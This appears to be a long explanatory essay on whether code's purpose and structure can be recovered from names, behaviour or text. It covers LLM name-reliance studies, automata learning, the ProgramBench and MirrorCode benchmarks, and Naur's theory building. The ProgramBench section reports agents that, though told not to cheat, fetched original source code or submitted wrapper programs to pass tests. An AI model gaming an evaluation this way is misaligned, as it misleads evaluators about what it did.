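Some apparent failures come from the grader. *ALIAS* (2026) tested models on writing specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how a system may behave over time. Renaming reduced the correctness of Claude Opus 4.8 by about a third, a drop that would count as memorization under one existing test. But the benchmark's grader depended on names. In a check on tasks that a model had not seen, renaming lowered its score by 4.2 percentage points under the name-based grader and by 1.3 points under a behaviour-based grader, and the second figure is compatible with no effect. *ALIAS* also found real memory effects. Training on particular specifications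 raised the probability a model assigned to their text, and renaming removed about half of that gain.

In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate programs from four languages into Python, and ran the translations to check them. They used both plain programs and versions disguised by methods that included renaming and inserting dead code. GPT-4.1 translated 92.9% of the plain programs correctly and 90.0% of the disguised ones. Qwen3-Coder-30B did slightly better on the disguised programs, at 90.5% against 88.3%. Most of the weaker models lost more, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 71.8% to 59.6%. Translation requires preserving a program's behaviour but not knowing its purpose, so these results suggest that strong models can get the information they need to translate a program from its operations.

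Wen and colleagues also tried having each model clean up the disguised code before translating it. For six of the seven models, this gave no improvement or made the translations worse. This is not very surprising, because any name a model restores is a guess based on the code it already has. The clean-up adds no new evidence about the program and gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

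GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.8 all have successors, and how much the best models of late 2026 still depend on names is an open question. Models of similar ability differ in how much they depend on names, which suggests that we shouldn't infer from general progress that newer models depend on them less.

### Following the wrong name

A model that does worse after renaming may have lost a useful clue or followed a false one. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested these separately. They asked models which of two descriptions fitted a piece of code, the correct one or one belonging to a different program. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 98.98% of the time with both the original names and placeholder names. When the names came from the other program, its accuracy fell to 76.11%.

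The placeholder result shows that the operations were enough to choose the right description. So in more than a fifth of cases, the model followed the wrong names over evidence it could otherwise use. That is a more serious failing than missing the purpose of an anonymous class.

In another example, GPT-3.5 had to finish a function that computes the mean absolute deviation of a list, which is the average distance of its numbers from their mean. It succeeded with the original names and with placeholder names. When the function's name was changed to `even_odd_count`, it wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference, even though the previous line computed a mean.

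Names had much less influence when Shen and colleagues asked for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, and the surrounding code was enough to determine it. Across 317 variables and three models, renaming the variable changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 percentage points. The models in this study are old, but the pattern makes sense for a system trained to predict ordinary code. Names in ordinary code are usually right, so relying on them usually improves predictions, and training provides few examples from which a model could learn when not to.

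Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, gave the students' questions to seven small models. The best of them, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, answered 63.8% of the questions correctly with the original names and 64.2% with meaningless ones, but only 51.8% with misleading ones. SmolLM3-3B showed the same pattern, with 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. Questions that were hard for the students tended to be hard for the four models trained to reason before answering, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. For the other three models, the correlations were close to zero.

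The most experienced students, by contrast, were more accurate with misleading names (55.56%) than with the original ones (40.48%). No model showed a gain of that size. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that experts reason from structure when names are unhelpful. That may be true, but the 55.56% figure corresponds to only about 27 answers, so the gain could be due to chance.

Reasoning before answering helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *CodeCrash* (2025) tested seventeen models and found that three reasoning models were much more robust than the rest, though plausible false cues could still lead them into long, unproductive reasoning. Training on renamed code also helps. In *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on data that included about 55 million pairs of original and renamed programs, treated as translations of each other.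 These models did better on tests of what code means than models with ordinary training. Some of the reliance on names therefore comes from the training data, and developers can reduce it.

A model may also repeat a wrong name even when it interprets the code correctly. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 obfuscated code for a simulation in which points push each other apart. The original code called the strength of this repulsion `attraction`. When asked to reconstruct readable code, the model kept the wrong name in all eight baseline runs. Yet in 15 of 17 runs with wrong names in the code, the model's comments or explanation correctly described what the operation did.

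Telling the model to check each name against the mathematics made no difference in 12 runs, but when it was asked to write a fresh implementation, `attraction` appeared in only one of five runs. A second program, which searched for paths, gave similar results. The evidence covers only two programs and comes from one author, who knew which names were wrong when scoring the comments. But it rules out a simple inability to work out the right name.

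Keeping the name may even have been a reasonable reading of the request, since someone who asks for a reconstruction may want the original author's names. A person who saw only the variable names in the output would conclude, probably wrongly, that the model had confused repulsion with attraction.

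## Does matching behaviour show matching structure?

In the experiments on names, the model or the student always had code to read. Suppose a company has lost the source code of its login program and has only a running copy. An engineer can send inputs to the copy, record its outputs, and write a replacement that gives the same outputs in every test. The replacement might still behave differently on inputs that nobody tried. Or it might behave identically on every input but compute its outputs through different steps.

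### Counting the functions that fit

A function that takes ten bits and returns one bit has 2^10 = 1,024 possible inputs. An observer who has recorded the outputs for 1,000 of them has seen almost 98% of the function's behaviour. But each of the other 24 outputs could be 0 or 1, so 2^24 = 16,777,216 functions match the record. Each further test halves that number, and only one function remains once every input has been tested.

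Testing every input is rarely practical. A function that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 585 years.

In practice, nobody treats all 16 million candidates as equally likely. If in all 1,000 tests the output was 1 exactly when the input contained an odd number of 1s, most people would expect the pattern to continue. That expectation is sensible, but it depends on a preference for simple rules that the observer had before looking at the data.

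Random testing can also support the weaker conclusion that a program is right on most inputs. If a replacement program gives the wrong output on at least 1% of inputs, its chance of passing 1,000 randomly chosen tests is at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. So an engineer whose program passes can be fairly confident that it is right more than 99% of the time, as long as future inputs resemble the tested ones. The calculation doesn't help with rare inputs or changed circumstances. If all the tests date from when the partner's lock lasted 36 seconds, they don't show what the program does when the lock lasts 60 seconds.

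### Experiments on machines with memory

Most programs have memory, so their output can depend on anything that has happened since they started. Edward Moore studied this case in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states, and each input moves the machine to its next state. The observer chooses the inputs and sees an output that depends on the state, but cannot see the state itself.

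Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify such a machine if the observer knows nothing else about it. For any machine and any experiment, there is another machine that would have produced the same results but would produce different ones in some longer experiment. The other machine can be a copy of the original with a counter added. For example, a login server could accept the correct password 1,000 times and refuse it on the 1,001st attempt, so someone who stopped after 1,000 attempts would have seen only normal behaviour.

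Knowing a limit on the machine's size changes this. If two machines with at most *n* states each behave differently at all, they differ on some sequence of fewer than 2*n* inputs. An observer who can restart a machine with two buttons and at most ten states could therefore determine its behaviour by trying all 524,288 sequences of 19 presses. With a limit of 50 states, there would be about 6 × 10^29 sequences of 99 presses to try.

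Cleverer experiments can't always avoid a large number of trials. For example, a two-button combination lock might open only after one particular sequence of 40 presses. Until someone enters that sequence, the lock behaves exactly like a box that never opens, and there are about 1.1 trillion sequences to try.

Dana Angluin showed in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) that a learner can do far better with help from a teacher. The learner tries to identify a machine that outputs yes or no for each sequence of inputs. It can ask for the machine's output on any sequence. It can also propose a complete machine and ask whether it is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a sequence on which the two machines differ.

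Angluin's algorithm keeps a table. Each row is a sequence that brings the machine to some state, and each column is a sequence to try from there. If two rows have different answers in any column, they lead to different states. Once every one-step extension of a row matches some row already in the table, the learner proposes a machine with one state for each distinct row. Each correction from the teacher reveals at least one more state, so learning a machine that needs *n* states takes at most *n* proposals. The total time is polynomial in *n* and the length of the longest correction.

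With the combination lock, the learner might first propose a box that never opens, and the teacher would have to reply with the combination. The reply spares the learner a search that would otherwise take a trillion attempts. Engineers seldom have such a teacher, so they usually use random tests instead, which give the weaker guarantee that the learner's proposal is right most of the time.

Angluin's algorithm recovers some structure from behaviour. It finds the smallest machine that gives the right answers, and this machine is unique except for the names of its states. But the real machine may be larger. A server might keep separate records for "locked after one failure" and "locked after two failures" but treat them identically. No experiment from outside could distinguish it from a server with a single locked state. Complete knowledge of a machine's behaviour therefore shows the least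 it must remember, but not everything it remembers or how it stores it.

### What reading the code can settle

If the engineer finds the lost source code, they no longer have to rely on tests, but Rice's theorem (1953) limits what they can determine from the code. The theorem concerns properties of the function a program computes, such as whether it ever returns 37. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

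The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can decide, for every program P, whether P eventually stops. Suppose a checker program could always decide correctly whether a program ever returns 37. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P and then returns 37. The new program returns 37 exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to decide whether P stops. Turing's result rules this out, so no such checker can exist.

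No procedure can therefore decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. So Angluin's teacher cannot be a computer program if the learner may propose arbitrary code.

The theorem still allows much useful analysis. An engineer can prove that a particular program is correct, and anyone can see what three lines of login code do. Automatic tools can handle many programs if they are allowed to answer "don't know" about others. The theorem also doesn't cover questions about a program's text or about what it does in a fixed number of steps. For example, a tool can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps. And a computer can always decide whether two machines with known, finite sets of states behave alike.

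### Rebuilding programs from their behaviour

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, May 2026) tested AI agents on a task much like the engineer's. An agent here is a language model that can run commands on a computer and see the results. The agents received an executable, the runnable form of a program, together with its documentation, and had to write a new program that behaved the same way. The 200 original programs ranged from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter.

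The agents could run the original as often as they liked within six hours, but file permissions stopped them from reading its machine code, and they had no internet access. They could use any programming language and design. In Moore's and Angluin's terms, they could ask for the output on any input, but they had no teacher to find their mistakes.

John Yang told Snorkel AI that the project chose to ignore implementation after Kilian Lieret remarked that the finished product was what mattered. The graders therefore compared only what the old and new programs did, such as the text they printed and the files they created. A separate agent, which could see the original source code, had written the 248,853 tests in advance, with a median of 770 per program. The agents rebuilding the programs never saw these tests.

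None of the nine models in the first round passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 passed at least 95% of the tests for 3.0% of the programs, Opus 4.6 did so for 2.5% and Sonnet 4.6 for 1.6%. The other six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, never reached 95%. The same programs tended to be hard for all the models. They did best on small utilities, and all of them did badly on FFmpeg and PHP.

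A perfect score would not have shown that two programs were equivalent, because the tests did not run all of the original code. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the source code the tests ran in a sample of 100 programs. The average was 79.7%, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. On average, then, the tests never ran about a fifth of the code, and a replacement could leave out whatever that code does without losing a point. For FFmpeg, the tests ran only 46.7% of the code.

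The opposite problem is that a test may demand something the agent had no reasonable way to discover. Yang and colleagues checked all 200 tasks and found none that tested undocumented commands. Some users of the benchmark disagree. They say the agents' documentation for seqtk, a tool for handling DNA sequences, left out two commands that the tests use. An undocumented command is a small version of the combination lock, because the agent could in principle have typed its name but had no reason to.

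### How the rebuilt code differed

Programs that behave similarly can be organized very differently. Yang and colleagues compared the originals with 207 rebuilt versions that passed at least 75% of their tests, and found these medians:

| | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3,068 | 1,173 |
| Code files | 15 | 3 |
| Depth of folders | 2 | 1 |

The models also divided their code into fewer functions. Among the programs that Opus 4.7 rebuilt well enough to be included, the median number of functions was 133 in the originals and 39 in the rebuilt versions. For GPT-5.4, the median was 88 in the originals and 9 in the rebuilt versions. The models chose the original's programming language in exactly half of all 1,800 attempts. Their most common choice was Python, although nearly all of the originals were in Rust, Go, C or C++.

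Missing functionality probably explains some of the difference in length, since a version that fails a quarter of its tests may lack whole features. These measures also describe how the code is arranged and give little information about the steps it follows. One long Python file could use the same algorithm as fifteen Rust files. So the comparison shows that programs with similar behaviour can be organized very differently, but it doesn't show how often the models used a different algorithm.

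Behaviour also doesn't reveal how an agent arrived at its program. In a separate trial, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges read the records of each attempt and flagged between 20% and 36% of tasks for three of the models, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code. A few agents had submitted a wrapper, a short program that passes every request to the original. A wrapper matches the original's behaviour perfectly, but writing one requires no knowledge of how the original works. Even with these records, the judges disagreed with each other on 40% to 57% of the tasks for those three models.

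An agent without internet access might still remember the source code from training. To make that memory less useful, Yang and colleagues repeated the test but required agents to use a different programming language from the original. The two Opus models did noticeably worse, the three GPT models each improved by 4.2%, and the rest hardly changed. If the models generally relied on remembered code, most of the scores should have fallen. But the language rule also pushed models towards Python, which may have suited some of them better, so the result is weak evidence either way about whether they relied on memory.

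### Later results and longer attempts

The first complete solution came within a week of the paper. Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*, reported that GPT-5.5 had passed every test for one program at two different settings for how long it reasons, writing the program in C at one setting and in Python at the other. The full set of tests did not distinguish the two programs, even though the languages work quite differently. Programmers usually translate C into machine code before running it and manage its memory by hand, while an interpreter runs Python and manages memory automatically.

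By October, researchers were using the benchmark to find out which kind of extra effort helps most. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested teams of GPT-5.6 models in which a lead agent could delegate work to others. Teams scored higher than single agents but cost three to seven times as much. The extra agents helped most with planning, which on this benchmark was largely probing the original program before writing code. Teams that delegated only planning matched the scores of teams that delegated everything, at half the cost. Planning-only teams gained 3.8 points for each extra $100, compared with at most 2.4 for any other arrangement.

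This makes sense if the main difficulty is finding out what the program does. On another benchmark, where agents receive an outline of the code and its tests, Samway and colleagues found that help with writing the code was more useful. Once a team had four agents checking the finished program, adding more provided little new information about the original.

The company Vetto, which has released a corrected set of 50 similar tasks, describes the work in much the same way. According to its *ProgramBench Vetted*, the documentation specifies only part of the behaviour, so the agent has to infer the rest by forming a hypothesis, testing it on the original program and revising it. This resembles Angluin's procedure, except that the agent has to look for its own counterexamples.

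*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organization Epoch AI developed with the evaluator METR, gives agents more help and much more time than ProgramBench. It has 25 target programs. As in ProgramBench, agents can run the original and read its documentation, but they also receive many of the tests. An agent could pass these by storing the expected outputs in a table and looking them up. Epoch AI therefore hides an average of 34% of the tests, and counts a program as solved only if the agent's version passes every test, including the hidden ones.

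The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the first MirrorCode results with 56%, although every model failed on the most complex programs. The same model had solved no ProgramBench tasks. The visible tests and the larger budget probably each explain part of the gap. Opus 4.7 spent an average of $3.81 on each ProgramBench task, while one run on a large MirrorCode program cost $2,600.

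Gotree, a set of tools for biologists, has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7's version took 14 hours and cost $251, while Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on an unusual case of a rarely used command for editing dates. If the benchmark had left out that test, the same code would have received a perfect score.

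The target programs are mostly open source, so models were probably trained on some of the original code. A model that has memorized the source could succeed by reproducing the original's structure without inferring anything from the program's behaviour. Epoch AI screened for memorization. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of being memorized and failed on some that did, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the results, though it may have contributed.

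### Two ways to add on a clock face

If a task is small enough, researchers can test a network on every possible input, which leaves only its structure uncertain. A common example is modular addition, or addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. A 59-hour clock has 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums, and a computer can check a network's answer to every one.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how one small Transformer did modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that similar networks can learn a second method.

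In both methods, the network places the numbers around a circle. With 59 numbers, *a* sits at the angle α = 2π*a*/59 and *b* at β = 2π*b*/59. The clock method adds the two angles, as if turning a clock hand by one amount and then the other. To do this, the network has to multiply coordinates, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. It then gives each possible answer *c*, at angle γ, a score proportional to cos(α + β − γ), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

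The pizza method starts by taking the midpoint between the two points, which requires only averaging their coordinates. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same straight line through the centre of the circle, like a cut across a pizza. The network gets the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on.

The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos((α − β)/2)|, so it depends on how far apart the two numbers are. If they are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre, which makes it hard to tell which line the midpoint is on. For numbers 29 apart on a 59-hour clock, the distance is less than 3% of its maximum. The network overcomes this problem by using several circles at once, each with the numbers arranged differently. On a circle where the numbers wrap around twice, the midpoint for the same pair is at more than 99% of the maximum distance.

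A clock network and a pizza network can give the same answer to all 3,481 sums while their scores follow different patterns. A pure clock network's score for the correct answer doesn't depend on the difference between the two numbers, but a pizza network's does, because it includes the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Zhong and colleagues used this pattern, among other measurements, to tell the two apart. Whether two networks appear to behave identically can therefore depend on whether the observer records only their final answers or also their scores.

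Small differences in a network's design and starting weights could determine which method it learned from the same training data. Some networks ran several methods in parallel. Examining the internals helped here because researchers already had two precise candidates to compare, but in general, several explanations may also fit one network's internals.

### One picture, two networks

Two networks can also produce the same outputs but respond very differently to changes. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole image.

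Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and software bred variations of them over many generations. One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a second network in the ordinary way to reproduce the same skull pixel by pixel. The two images were almost identical.

The researchers then changed individual weights to see how each one affected the image. In the Picbreeder network, some weights controlled meaningful parts of the image, and changing one of them opened and closed the skull's mouth. The network also computed the skull's left–right symmetry once and reused it. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the image in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a face, and the two halves could stop matching. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a fractured entangled representation.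 They suspect that large models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at generalizing and at learning new things.

The example proves that two networks can produce the same output and differ in structure, but it is much weaker evidence about large models. These networks are tiny, and the trained one learned to reproduce only one picture, so its training did not reward treating the mouth as a unit. If it had also been trained to draw skulls with open mouths, a weight that moves the mouth would have been useful. A language model trains on text about an enormous number of related situations, so its training more strongly favours reusing what it has learned.

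### When success requires a model of the world

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent does well enough on all goals up to a certain length, its policy determines a model of its environment, meaning the probability of each outcome of each action in each state. The longer the goals and the better the agent's performance, the more accurate the model.

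The proof shows how to extract the model by asking the agent to choose between bets. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely a login is to succeed after a pause. The agent's goal is to try 25 logins and get the result it commits to beforehand, which can be either at most *k* successes or more than *k*. An agent that maximises its chance of meeting the goal will choose the more likely result. The experimenter repeats the question for each value of *k* and notes where the agent's choice changes. If it switches at *k* = 15, the probability of success is about 15/25, or 0.6.

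If *p* is the true probability, *n* is the largest number of steps in a goal, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with 25 logins takes about 51 steps, because the agent has to return to the starting state before each attempt. For an agent that always does as well as possible (δ = 0), the estimate of 0.6 is guaranteed to be within about 0.1 of the true value. Getting within 0.01 would take goals of roughly 5,000 steps.

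The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe them completely and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. Most importantly, the agent has to do well on every goal of the relevant length, including odd ones such as succeeding at exactly the right number of logins. A real coding agent can be very useful on the tasks people give it and still be bad at these odd goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have such a model, because it has to know only which action is best and doesn't need the probabilities for that.

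Behaviour does reveal something about structure in this case, because the theorem covers an enormous range of behaviour. An experimenter who can set an agent thousands of goals can work out what it would predict, whereas watching it pursue one goal reveals little. The experimenter has to know the goals, since inferring them from a policy is a separate problem.

However, the theorem shows only that the model can be calculated from the policy. It doesn't show that the network stores the probabilities in a separate component or calculates them by any particular method. An agent with clock-like internals and one with pizza-like internals could both satisfy the theorem.

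### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They trained a Transformer to predict planets' positions in simulated solar systems, and it became very accurate. They then asked whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of their distance.

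Their method, called an inductive bias probe, trains the model a little further on a small amount of data from a new task that depends on the structure in question, then checks how the model extrapolates. If the model has organized its knowledge around that structure, its extrapolations should be consistent with it. Unlike an ordinary probe, this method tests whether the model relies on the structure when it learns.

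For the planets, the new task was to predict the force on each planet, and the orbit model did badly. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for simple formulas to describe the model's predictions, and the formula it found looked nothing like Newton's. Different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. The same search recovered Newton's law when they applied it to a predictor that had access to the true masses and positions.

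Similarly, they found that models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello tended to treat two board positions as alike if both allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces were arranged differently. Knowing the legal next moves is enough to predict the next move in a list, so training did not require the models to tell such positions apart.

The two papers are compatible because they mean different things by a world model. Richens and colleagues mean a set of predictions about what will happen next. The orbit model has this, since it accurately predicts each planet's next position. Vafa and colleagues were looking for the law that generates the positions, which a model doesn't need in order to predict them. Astronomers could forecast planetary motion from Kepler's ellipses decades before Newton explained the ellipses by a force.

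The training also differed. Richens and colleagues assume an agent that chooses actions and succeeds at a very wide range of goals, whereas the orbit model learned only from observations and had one task. If it had also needed to steer spacecraft around planets of unfamiliar mass, ellipses copied from past orbits would have worked poorly, and representing the gravitational force would have helped.

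The negative result is also open to some doubt, because a model might contain the information needed to calculate forces but not learn to use it from a small amount of further training. Vafa and colleagues' experiment shows that the orbit model didn't readily build on Newton's law, which is what matters for predicting how it will handle a new task. It doesn't show that the information was absent.

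*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) responded by changing how the network learns. The original model divided space into small cells and predicted the next cell as if it were a word. When the researchers instead trained the network to predict continuous coordinates and added noise to the training positions, it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it learned to represent the force on the planet.

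A network can calculate a planet's velocity from two recent positions, but it also needs the strength of the star's pull to predict where the planet will go next. With a longer history, a network can instead fit an ellipse and continue along the curve. Both networks predict orbits, but they differ because one was allowed to use more of the past.

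## Why are the reasons for code hard to recover from the code?

An engineer who finds the lost source code of the login program still can't tell whether the 37 came from the partner's lock, a guess about dropped connections or a forgotten debugging session. Someone once knew the reason, and it may survive in that person's memory or an old email, or it may be lost. Programmers have argued since the 1980s about how much of this knowledge anyone can recover.

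### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' minds, and that the program's text is secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. A person with a theory can do something well and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue about it. This takes more than skill, since many people can fish well or talk grammatically without being able to say how they do it.

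According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that its documents don't enable anyone else to do:

- explain which part of the world each piece of the program deals with, and which parts of the world the program leaves out;
- explain why each piece is the way it is;
- respond well to a request for a change, by seeing how the new demand resembles something the program already does.

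Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form a computer can run. Group A had written one for a programming language. Group B wanted to extend the language slightly and run it on a different computer, so it obtained A's annotated code, written design discussions and personal advice. When B proposed ways to add the extensions, A found that in several major cases the proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. B had instead suggested patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. A's members saw this instantly and proposed simple solutions that used the existing structure.

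Other programmers took over B's compiler without any help from A. About ten years later, a member of A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but so many miscellaneous additions had piled up that the structure was no longer useful.

According to Naur, programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all behave correctly, but only some of them fit the theory behind the program. To tell which ones fit, a programmer has to recognize similarities between situations in the world. Naur thought nobody could write down rules for recognizing these similarities, just as nobody can for recognizing a face or a tune. He concluded that rebuilding a theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". In his view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. He thought a new team would usually do better to discard the program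 text and solve the problem afresh.

The compiler story supports a weaker conclusion than this. B failed to apply what A had written about the facilities, but that doesn't show that better documents or better readers would also have failed. The argument about rules also has a gap, because people learn to recognize a composer's style from recordings without anyone stating the criteria. A reader might likewise learn a program's design from its text and a long record of past changes, even if nobody could turn that design into rules.

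In a milder version of his claim, Naur says that reviving a program takes a lot of work and may produce a theory that differs from the original. This seems largely right, and the reason is that the code underdetermines the theory. A new team could build a theory that accounts for every line and leads to sensible changes, and still be wrong about what the original programmers had in mind.

### Can a language model hold such a theory?

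*Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back* (Dave, 2025) argues that people develop theories by doing the work, while language models take in only the output of that work. On this view, the theory a model seems to have when it explains a program is an illusion. The essay borrows a comparison from Ryle, in which building a theory is like digging and gravelling a path, and having one is like strolling along it afterwards.

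This describes training on text fairly well, but it leaves out what coding agents do afterwards. An agent can run a program, change it, see what breaks and try again, which is also how a new employee learns a program. Ryle's definition also weakens the charge of illusion, because he defined having a theory by what a person is able to do. If a model could explain a program, justify its parts and modify it well for years, a critic would have to name some ability it still lacked.

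In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke argues that agents do build theories. One of his two reasons is that they make working changes to real programs. He concedes that they might do this by matching patterns from similar programs in their training data, or by building small local theories that are good enough as long as nobody piles too many on top of each other. This concession is serious because Group B's patches in Naur's story might well have worked too, so a working change is weak evidence that whoever made it understood the design.

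His other reason is that the agents' logs are full of hypotheses about how a system works, which the agents then test and revise. He refuses to believe that anything could debug a million lines of code without building a theory. The logs are better evidence, because the result of a test affects what the agent tries next. But most debugging hypotheses are about what the program does, so an agent can find out exactly why a login fails without learning why somebody chose 37.

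Goedecke's account suggests that the agents' theories are still much poorer than his. He finds that an agent's work doesn't fit his mental model of the system about 80% of the time, and he submits only about 10% of what the agents produce. These are one engineer's estimates, but his situation closely resembles that of A's members reviewing B's proposals.

Goedecke thinks the bigger problem is that agents can't keep a theory once they have built it, so they start from scratch in each new session. Notes help a little, but he expects more from very long sessions, or from letting agents update their own weights as they learn about a program. If he is right, the limitation comes from how developers currently set agents up, and we can infer little from it about whether a model could hold a theory at all. A good test would be to give an agent a long series of changes to one program and see whether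 the later ones still make use of the original structure.

Such a test would measure how well an agent understands the design, which matters most for maintenance, but not whether the agent had recovered the author's reasons. An agent could maintain the function very well on the theory that the login wait must outlast the lock, even if the author had only been thinking about dropped connections.

### What working programmers can't find out

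Researchers have watched and surveyed programmers to find out how often they need to know such reasons. LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006) ran two surveys and eleven interviews for *Maintaining Mental Models*. Many of the problems they found arose because knowledge existed only in people's memories, and developers had to spend great effort exploring the code and interrupting their teammates to recover it.

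For *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams*, Ko, DeLine and Venolia (2007) observed seventeen Microsoft developers in 90-minute sessions and sorted the information the developers looked for into 21 types. The question "Why was the code implemented this way?" went unanswered second most often, after the question of what code had caused a particular program state. Many of the teams were fixing bugs, which may have affected the ranking.

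Ko and colleagues found that design knowledge was usually only in coworkers' minds, so developers asked each other and had to wait if the right person was away. Fifteen of the seventeen developers put off decisions because they lacked design knowledge. Some reasons were written down, scattered among emails, bug reports and personal notebooks, but developers rarely searched these because they expected them to be out of date. One developer described long design meetings that ended in agreement, and said that "what never gets written in the spec is why we decided on that".

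In 2010, Thomas LaToza and Brad Myers published a survey of questions about code that developers find hard to answer. LaToza, in *Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs*, reproduces the results. Of 371 questions, 42 were about rationale, more than in any of the other twenty categories:

| Question | Times reported |
|---|---|
| Why wasn't it done this other way? | 15 |
| Why was it done this way? | 14 |
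| Was this intentional, accidental, or a hack? | 9 |
| How did this ever work? | 4 |

The most common of these questions is why the code wasn't written another way. One developer wanted to know why the original author hadn't used a certain library function, and whether there was "a good reason or just ignorance", but the finished program looks the same in both cases.

These studies are old and measure what people found difficult without help from language models. A model can now answer many of the survey's other questions, such as where a program changes a variable, in seconds. But questions about rationale are often hard because information is missing, and reading the code faster doesn't supply it.

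### From code to concepts

Before asking why an author made a choice, a reader usually has to work out what the code is for, and even this takes more than knowing the rules of the programming language. Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster named this problem in *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* (1993). Concept assignment is the task of finding human concepts and matching them to the parts of a program that carry them out. They point out that saying a program "reserves an airline seat" is quite different from listing its instructions to request a seat, check that it is available and mark it as reserved. The short description connects the code to what a person knows about flights, passengers and air travel in general, whereas the list describes only operations in the programming language.

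Biggerstaff and colleagues distinguish programming concepts, such as sorting and searching, from human concepts, such as reserving a seat. A tool can often recognize a sorting routine from its steps, because those steps are what make it a sorting routine. Steps alone don't identify a seat reservation, since the same operations on numbers and tables could reserve a hotel room. The researchers conclude that no algorithm can match human concepts to code with complete confidence. People do it by collecting clues until they are confident enough.

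One of their examples is a group of variable declarations from a C program, with names such as `brkpts` and `brkat`. The declarations sit between two blank lines, share parts of their names and have comments that mention breakpoints, the places where a debugger pauses a program. Someone who knows how debuggers work would expect to find a table of saved instructions and a table of their locations, and both are there. Each clue is weak by itself, but together they strongly suggest that the declarations are for managing breakpoints.

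People with more background knowledge can work out the purpose of code much faster. LaToza describes an experiment in which developers studied unfamiliar code. After 51 minutes, a less experienced developer was still describing how the code went through the lines, compared each value with the correct one and changed those that differed. An experienced developer needed one minute to say, "Well, this is just updating a cache."

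Language models have read about many caches, debuggers and airlines, so they should be good at guessing which concepts a piece of code represents. But identifying the concept correctly still leaves most questions about rationale unanswered. For example, knowing that a login function retries a failed login after a pause doesn't explain why the pause is that long.

### Where developers write their reasons down

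Developers do write down some of their reasons. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, April 2026) traced where those reasons appear for 63 commits from five open-source Java projects. A commit is a recorded set of changes to a program's files, usually with a short message from its author. It may have a related issue, where people report and discuss a problem, and a pull request, where a developer proposes the change and others comment on it.

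The researchers started from a taxonomy by Al Safwan and colleagues, which divides the rationale for a change into fifteen components. They dropped five that anyone can look up in the project's records, such as who made the change and when, and a sixth, benefits, because it overlapped too much with need. Two people then read 2,602 sentences from the relevant messages, discussions and comments, and labelled each sentence that expressed one of the other nine components. They found 253 such sentences, covering seven components:

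| Component | Commits (of 63) | Where the sentences were |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: what the change should achieve | 61 | commit messages 68, pull requests 61, elsewhere 17 |
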